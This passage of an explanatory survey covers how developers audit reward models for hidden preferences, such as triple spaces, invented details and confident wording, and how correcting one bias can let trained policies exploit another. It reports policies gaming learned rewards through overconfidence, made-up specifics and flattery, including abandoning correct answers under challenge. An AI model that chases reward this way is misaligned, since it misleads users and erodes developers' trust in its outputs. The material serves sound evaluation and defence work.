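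1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes traits that might explain the differences. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for faults in answers that the reward model actually rated highly.
2. A language model edits each proposed trait into a sample of answers. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions with and without it.
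3. The search keeps the traits with the best combinations of high bias strength and low approval from the judge. A trait ranks in the top group if no other trait beats it on both counts.
4. A language model writes four variations of each surviving trait, and the search returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the researchers test the remaining traits on new prompts, using editing models from three companies and correcting for the number of traits. They then remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

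The main runs started with 64 traits per topic and had at most ten left before the final step.

### Triple spaces and invented details

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, their short name for the Llama-based Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice, dreams and workplace emails, and had language models generate the prompts. The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven topics. Ten of these were statistically significant on unseen prompts for both the reward model and the judge. An effect counted only if it held for at least two of the three editing models.

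The table shows seven of the 17 candidates, with the range of results across the editing models. The first five passed for both the reward model and the judge.

| Trait | Topic | Bias strength | Judge chose the version with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Explains technical terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
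| Quotes a named official without a source | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Puts three spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Claims to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50% |
| Uses long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok videos | 0.27 to 6.37 | 18% to 33% |

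The triple spaces surprised the researchers most. None of the sampled answers had them, but one had a typo, which led the search to propose spelling mistakes as a trait. Later rounds changed this to doubled words, then extra spacing and finally triple spaces. Skywork-V2-8B penalized spelling mistakes and doubled words, so someone who had tested only spelling mistakes would have found nothing wrong.

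The unsourced quotations led the researchers to write a broader trait by hand, in which the answer gives specific but false details about an event that never happened. Its bias strength was 2.52, and the judge chose the version with the false details only 15.6% of the time. The search had found one symptom of the preference for false details, so a developer should read the edited answers as well as the trait descriptions.

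### A preference for lists that appears only in how-to questions

Before running the search, Wang and colleagues measured the bias strength of several formats separately on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of public datasets and on 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks. The table shows results for four of these formats, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Format | Broad mixture | How-to guides |
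|---|---|---|
| List | 0.02 ± 0.14 | 2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Bold text | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

Skywork-V2-8B had no measurable preference for lists on the broad mixture, but on how-to questions, adding a list raised the score by 2.30 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.30-point lead gives the version with the list a 91% chance of winning, compared with 50.5% for a 0.02-point lead.

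Bias strength is an average, so it can hide a narrow shift, as accuracy can. If how-to questions made up 1% of a test set and lists had no effect elsewhere, the overall bias strength would be only 0.023. But a separate test on how-to questions showed the preference for lists clearly with only 64 prompts.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on 20 topics, with 240 cases each. Bias strength ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, but averaged only 0.07 across all topics.

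The preference for lists may be reasonable, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide, but the researchers did not ask the judge about it in this comparison. The size of the preference still matters to a developer. If a new version of a reward model gained the same preference for legal or medical questions, a test on mixed prompts could miss it.

### Traits that the search is likely to miss

Wang and colleagues tested what the search might overlook by planting biases in a reward model's scores. They added random noise and a fixed bonus for one of three traits: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists. They then checked whether the first step of the search proposed the trait that received the bonus.

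It did so most often when the trait was neither very rare nor very common among the sampled answers. Each condition had only ten trials, so the rates are uncertain. Five successes out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

The search is therefore weakest for the rare traits that accuracy also tends to miss. If 1% of answers name a brand, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Later rounds can reach traits absent from the sample. They reached triple spaces this way, but only because of a lucky typo. In a separate comparison, five rounds of mutation found more than a single round with the same total of 320 candidates, but the researchers ran each version only once.

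A trait can also be so common that its effect on reward is hard to detect in sampled answers. If a policy puts a list in almost every answer, the sample has few answers without lists for comparison. A developer can still test the effect of lists directly by editing them out.

The first step often proposed the right trait even when the noise was much stronger than the planted bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model was not relying strictly on the scores. Headings, lists and "Sure" are common in chatbot answers, so the model may have proposed them whatever the scores were. A preference for an obscure brand would probably be harder to find. The researchers conclude that they are unlikely to have missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but a narrow shift may be neither obvious nor pervasive.

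### Adding a trait and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* starts with two answers to the same prompt and proposes traits that might explain why one scored higher. To test each trait, an editing model adds it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score.

When GPT-4o proposed the traits for the reward model FsfairX, 35.57% passed both checks, so many plausible explanations were wrong. About 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. The researchers then trained a small language model on the proposals that had passed and failed. Its proposals for new pairs passed 48.44% of the time. Training also helped with two other reward models, but the pass rate stayed below half for all three.

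To look for biases, the researchers took 50 answer pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a trait only if it passed both checks and came from a pair in which the reward model disagreed with people's choice. A language model then filtered the traits further, leaving six: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, straying into related topics, precise-sounding uncertainty and assertive phrasing, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

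The researchers then edited these traits into rejected answers and trained RM-Mistral-7B to keep scoring those answers lower. The advantage of this training over training on general preference data varied widely. On JudgeBiasBench, which tests for biases in judges, it was 4.4 points for RM-Mistral-7B but only 0.3 for a newer Skywork model.

*DynaCF* uses edited answers while a reward model is still training. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, change the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the better answer in each pair. If a pair's lead changes a lot or reverses, that pair gets less weight:

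weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity).

Sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for reversals. Suppose an answer leads by 0.8, and two edits reduce its lead to 0.5 and 0.3. The changes are 0.3 and 0.5, so the sensitivity is 0.4, and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

This method raised accuracy on RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average score on RewardBench 2 rose only from 67.9% to 68.0%, so it barely reflected the improvement.

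When the researchers calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the same RM-Bench comparisons fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A reward model's reliance on surface traits develops during training, so an early test can be out of date by the end, and developers should repeat the counterfactual tests on the final version. Fixed rules also cover only the traits they were written for.

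### When an edit changes more than the trait

The main weakness of all these tests is that an edit may change something besides the target trait. In one example from *RewardExplainer*, the trait was inviting the user to specify which type of wave they meant. The lower-scoring answer ended with an odd question, "Are there water waves on the moon?", and the editing model replaced it with the invitation. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but some of the gain may have come from removing the odd question.

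In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how such side effects can make a reward model look biased when it isn't. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to begin with a consonant, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, as if beginning with a vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

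Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrites the new version so that it begins with a vowel again, and the tester compares the two rewrites, ignoring the original. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the difference is zero. In general, the score difference for one answer is

- r(trait removed, then restored) − r(trait removed), if the original has the trait
- r(trait added) − r(trait added, then removed), if it does not.

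As Reber and colleagues added typos to more words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

They prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit. If a language model lengthens an answer when making it warmer and shortens it when making it colder, the length differences do not cancel. Second, the side effects must contribute to the score separately from the trait being tested. A reward model that penalizes typos only in formal answers would break this assumption in a test of formality.

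Double rewriting also fails if the trait makes no sense for the answer. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Even when the traits make sense, the instructions may call for several changes at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their editing model to make vague answers more precise by going deeper into one aspect, which changes breadth as well as precision.

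Reber and colleagues found that, on ordinary data, double rewriting gave much smaller length effects than comparing natural long and short answers. Some apparent length bias may therefore come from other differences between the answers. They also tested OffsetBias, a reward model designed to correct biases in FsfairX. It reduced the length bias by less than a simple comparison suggested, and the correction may have introduced a new shift by penalizing complex answers.

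Wang and colleagues used three editing models and told them not to correct mistakes. They compared each edited answer with the original instead of rewriting twice. Using several editing models can show when a result depends on one model's peculiarities. In the test of long bullet points, for example, the bias strength was 6.37 with edits by GPT-5-mini, 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Any unintended change that all three models tend to make would still distort the result.

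The comparison also assumes that the original answer lacks the trait. In the conspiracy topic, a third of the original answers already had one of the tested traits, praising vigilance as responsible scepticism. In those pairs the edit may add little or nothing, so the test probably underestimates the bias.

These problems matter less when a developer compares two versions of a reward model. Both score the same edited text, so the effect of accidentally correcting a typo cancels out if both versions reward the correction equally.

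### When the judge does not object

A search that relies on a judge model can find only traits that the judge rejects. If the judge also favours flattery, the search will miss it, however strongly the reward model rewards it. Using several editing models to make the pairs doesn't help, because the same judge still evaluates them.

The search also excludes traits that the judge neither favors nor disfavors. Adding "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 points, but the judge was evenly split between answers with and without the phrase, so it did not count as a bias. The phrase is harmless in a single answer but could become tiresome if training spread it to half of all answers. A search like this could miss a reward model's preference for goblins for the same reason.

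The judge may also reject something that people want. Among answers to conspiracy theorists, it usually preferred those that did not suggest professional help for distress, and some readers would disagree with that preference. Wang and colleagues kept only traits that seemed undesirable to people, but they did not survey people to check.

Instead of a judge model, a developer could use human labels, as *RewardExplainer* does, or questions with known answers. They could also read through every trait with a large bias strength, regardless of the judge model's output.

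When a reward model is retrained, its old version can replace the judge. Wang and colleagues note that their method can compare any two models to find traits that one rewards and the other doesn't. The comparison would therefore reveal a habit that the new version had started to reward, even if that habit is neither good nor bad.

### Looking inside the reward model

A tester can look for a trait in the reward model's internal activity instead of editing many answers. This has worked best for traits chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues found their ten Markdown features by using 500 counterfactual pairs to look for features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. Most of the leading candidates were in the first few layers of the network.

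They used sparse autoencoders trained on the original language model, before it became a reward model. The autoencoders reproduced the reward model's activity well up to layer 9 but poorly after that, probably because reward training had changed the later layers more. This made them least reliable in the layers where a new preference might be most likely to appear.

A sparse autoencoder can also be part of the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one in which the score is a simple weighted sum:

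score = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Their larger model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer, so a tester can see exactly which ones raised a score. The harder part is knowing what they mean. GPT-4o described each feature from passages that activated it, such as one for ethical considerations, but some features were rarely or never active and had no description. A feature for a brand would go unnoticed if the brand did not appear in those passages.

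*BiasReducer* (2026) points out that splitting activity into features does not determine which feature stands for which trait. It therefore trains certain features to represent traits such as length, sycophancy and confidence, so someone has to choose the traits first. Probes also require this choice, because they are simple classifiers or directions fitted to examples with and without a trait. Fein and colleagues used probes to reduce length bias.

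Unknown preferences have proved harder to find. Wang and colleagues searched for undesirable features that raised the reward, but had less success than with edited answers. They think such searches deserve more study.

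## Testing on answers the policy would produce

Testers choose benchmark pairs and edited answers before training starts, but policy optimization changes which answers the reward model scores. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with triple spaces and no test answer contains them, the tests can't reveal the preference. A policy that occasionally writes triple spaces can still learn to write more of them. Adding test cases helps only if they resemble the answers that training will produce.

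In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of answers. The audit distribution, μ_aud, is the source of prompts and answers on which a developer tests the reward model, such as RewardBench 2. The policy-induced distribution is what arises when a policy π answers prompts x from a source D:

μ_π(x, y) = D(x) · π(y|x).

Each policy has its own μ_π, so this distribution changes throughout training while μ_aud stays fixed.

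A low average error on μ_aud does not guarantee a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, proves that a bound on a reward model's expected error does not in general ensure low regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's true reward and the best it could achieve. For example, suppose that one answer in 100,000 has an odd format, both in the test set and among the reference policy's answers, and the reward model overrates this format by 2 points. The average error is only 0.00002 points, but with a KL weight λ of 0.1, the optimal policy uses the format in 99.98% of answers.

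### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a developer corrects a bias in a reward model. The correction may work, but it may also lead the policy to exploit a different trait, an effect they call bias substitution.

Suppose a reward model overrates both long answers and confident ones. Let φ₁ be an answer's length, φ₂ its confidence and φ₃ its true quality, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is R = φ₃, but the reward model gives

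r = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃.

The developer notices the length bias and subtracts φ₁, leaving φ₂ + φ₃. If the three traits are independent and normally distributed in the test set, the correction succeeds by two measures: pairwise accuracy rises from 69.6% to 75.0%, and length no longer predicts the reward.

The effect on the policy depends on how the traits go together in the reference policy's answers. If its longer answers hedge more, the bonus for length had been holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. If its longer answers are also better, removing the bonus lowers quality. When the traits follow a normal distribution, the changes at the optimum are

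change in average confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / λ

change in average quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / λ.

The table shows four reference policies with λ = 1. It adapts the example in Lamparth and colleagues' proof, except that here, when length and confidence are linked, longer answers are less confident.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
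|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The developer sees accuracy rise from 69.6% to 75.0% in all four cases, because the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same.

### What a fixed test set cannot distinguish

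Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for any λ above zero, there are four reference policies that lead to these four outcomes while everything measurable on μ_aud stays the same. That includes the joint distribution of the original score, the corrected score, the true reward and all the traits. Even a developer who knew the true reward of every test answer could not tell the outcomes apart.

The theorem applies to pairwise accuracy, the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, and bias strength on a fixed set of edited answers. Adding a sycophancy subset to a benchmark doesn't avoid the problem, because the new cases are also part of μ_aud.

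However, the theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. The four cases differ only in the reference policy, and a developer usually knows which policy they will train. If the test answers come from that policy, the developer can use them to estimate what optimization will do. The result counts most strongly against using one benchmark score to certify a reward model for any policy.

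A second theorem gives a way to separate the outcomes. The developer also needs answers from the policies optimized with the original and corrected rewards, plus a list of traits that should not affect quality. If π is the policy trained on the original reward and π′ the one trained on the corrected reward, the required quantities are

ΔJ = average true reward under μ_π′ − average true reward under μ_π

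Δⱼ = average of trait j under μ_π′ − average of trait j under μ_π.

The sign of ΔJ shows whether the correction helped, and a nonzero Δⱼ for any trait other than the corrected one shows that the policy has shifted along that trait. This is nearly true by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these averages. In practice, the hard parts are measuring true reward and choosing which traits to track. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution only among those three. Opposite changes on different prompts can also cancel out in Δⱼ, so it is worth calculating separately for important groups of prompts.

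### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty, making 12 runs in total.

The trained policies answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. They also stated the probability that each of their TriviaQA answers was right. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

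| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 (161 to 179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% (60 to 63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% (29 to 52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% (82 to 85) |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. A developer who checked only those two measures would have missed that it also made stated confidence less reliable. With the largest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 points to 43, and the AUC for using stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left both measures about the same, so the penalty caused the decline.

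Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution. Fein and colleagues found in their earlier tests that reward models often score confident answers above hedged ones. Hedging also takes extra words, so a length penalty further discourages it. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model rewarded confidence more strongly in the new policy's answers, so the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. They also used only one reward model, one starting policy and one set of training prompts.

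Length is also linked to other traits. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery. In the GRPO runs, however, policies abandoned a correct answer after a user challenged it 58%, 65% and 60% of the time under the three penalties, with no clear trend.

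### Published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. One, from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), estimates the average reward at each answer length and subtracts it from the score. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers per prompt, and each reward model picked the best one, once with the correction and once without.

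On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length over the five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but the average within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and how often a judge preferred the answers picked with the correction, after adjusting for length.

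| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Ai2 Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

All three Skywork models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. Win rates changed little, but the Ai2 model's accuracy in choosing answers to school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

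The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the reward model's internal activity. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four of them, but the Ai2 model's win rate fell to 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein helped develop this correction and ran Huang and colleagues' method at one fixed, untuned strength, so the comparison may favour their own method. Neither test tracked traits other than length, so where quality fell, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution.

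Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training. None gave enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without shifting the policy towards another unwanted trait, though many of the corrections may work well. For five methods, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the best-of-64 tests. Another 12 papers reported better policies but did not track a full set of other traits, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. No paper measured how confident the trained policy sounded.

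### Scoring the reference policy's answers

A developer can run three tests on the policy's own answers before full optimization. Scoring samples from the reference policy takes the least compute and involves no optimization. A best-of-N audit applies some optimization by selecting high-scoring answers, but it leaves the policy unchanged. A pilot run trains the policy for a short time and takes the most compute.

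The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the reference policy and checks whether the reward model scores answers with a given trait higher than other answers to the same prompt. The reference policy's answers are a sensible place to start because, as Shang and colleagues proved, errors on answers the policy almost never writes have little effect early in training. Scoring the same answers with the old and new reward models shows whether retraining changed the link between the trait and the reward.

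The developer can also estimate roughly how often the trait would appear after full optimization by applying the formula for the KL-penalized optimum to the scores. The developer gives each sampled answer the weight exp(r/λ), divides each weight by the total for that prompt, and adds up the results for the answers with the trait.

Suppose the reference policy writes four answers to the kettle question, with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the top one contains a list. With λ = 0.2, the relative weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so the answer with the list gets 64% of the total weight despite being 25% of the sample. With λ = 0.05, it gets 98%, and the forecast depends almost entirely on that one answer. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this method becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely writes. Fluri and colleagues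 found that low error could coexist with high regret in the same situation.

### A best-of-N audit

In a best-of-N audit, the developer compares how often a trait appears in the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt with how often it appears in all the answers. If the trait is unrelated to the reward, the two rates should be about equal for any N. If answers with the trait tend to score higher, its rate among the highest-scoring answers should rise as N grows.

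In an invented example, a developer samples 64 answers to each of 400 prompts to test whether a new reward model favours answers that express complete certainty. A classifier finds this trait in 5.0% of the 25,600 answers. When N is below 64, the developer uses only the first N answers to each prompt.

| N | Winners with the trait | Rate | Rise over the base rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
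| 4 | 28 of 400 | 7.0% | 2.0 points | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| 16 | 40 of 400 | 10.0% | 5.0 points | 2.1 to 7.9 |
| 64 | 56 of 400 | 14.0% | 9.0 points | 5.6 to 12.4 |

The interval at N = 64 comes from the standard error of the winners' rate:

√(0.14 · 0.86 / 400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points,

which gives 9.0 ± 1.96 · 1.7, with small differences due to rounding. This treats the base rate as exact, which is reasonable for a rough audit because it comes from far more answers. A more careful calculation would find the difference between the winner and the average answer for each prompt, then use the variation in those differences.

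The rise could be chance at N = 4 but is clear at N = 64. The rate at N = 64 is still far below the 96% it would reach if answers with the trait always won, so the preference is modest. The KL-penalized optimum could have a rate above or below 14%, depending on λ.

To find out how much of the rise is due to retraining, the developer runs the old reward model on the same answers. Suppose only 28 of its winners at N = 64 have the trait, or 7.0%. On 34 prompts, only the new model's winner has it, and on six prompts only the old model's does. The difference is 28/400, or 7.0 points, and its standard error is

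√(34 + 6 − 28² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.015.

The 95% confidence interval is about 4.0 to 10.0 points, so the new reward model has shifted towards answers that express certainty.

A rise in the audit does not prove that the reward model favours the trait itself. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a reward model with no preference for a trait in isolation can still make it more common when the trait accompanies better answers. Scoring edited answers can help to tell these two cases apart. If adding certainty to an answer doesn't raise its score, but answers that express certainty keep winning, they are probably winning because of their quality or some other rewarded trait.

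The audit covers only traits that the developer measures. An automated search like Wang and colleagues' can suggest traits to measure, and reading the winners alongside randomly chosen answers to the same prompts may suggest more. The audit also cannot reveal traits that are absent from the reference policy's sampled answers, even if the policy might develop them during training.

### A pilot run

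In a pilot run, the developer trains the reference policy briefly with the new reward model, then measures how often each trait appears. This can reveal behaviour that can't be found by selecting from existing answers, because each update changes what the policy writes next. The developer repeats the run with the old reward model as a control, so that changes caused by optimizing against either model are not attributed to retraining the reward model.

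Several seeds are necessary because thousands of answers from one run can't show how different another run would be. Suppose that, with four seeds, the new reward model produces 2, 3, 5 and 6 points more of a trait than the old one. The average difference is 4.0 points, with a standard error of 0.9. With only four runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points. Lamparth and colleagues' results show how much uncertainty can remain. Their interval for TriviaQA accuracy with the largest penalty ran from 29% to 52%.

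They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with a measure of quality from a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. They count a trait as changed if the difference is larger than sampling noise would explain. They don't correct for the number of traits, because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution. A developer can use new prompts and seeds to check any trait that appears to have changed.

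A difference between the two runs can also come from the scale of the rewards. In the example with length and confidence, removing the length bonus reduces the standard deviation of the test-set scores from 1.73 to 1.41, so with the same λ, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is about 22% stronger relative to the reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction, or rescaling the corrected reward to match the original.

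If quality falls in the pilot, the developer can repeat the pilot with weaker versions of the correction. If a length penalty at half strength gives better answers than no penalty, the full penalty was probably too strong. If no strength helps, the correction may be removing something that makes answers better. Lamparth and colleagues also advise testing with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

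A short pilot run may end before a rare trait spreads. Measuring trait rates at several points during training helps, because a rate still rising at the end may keep rising in the full run. The pilot also produces the scored outputs needed for the kind of comparison OpenAI used to trace the reward for goblins.
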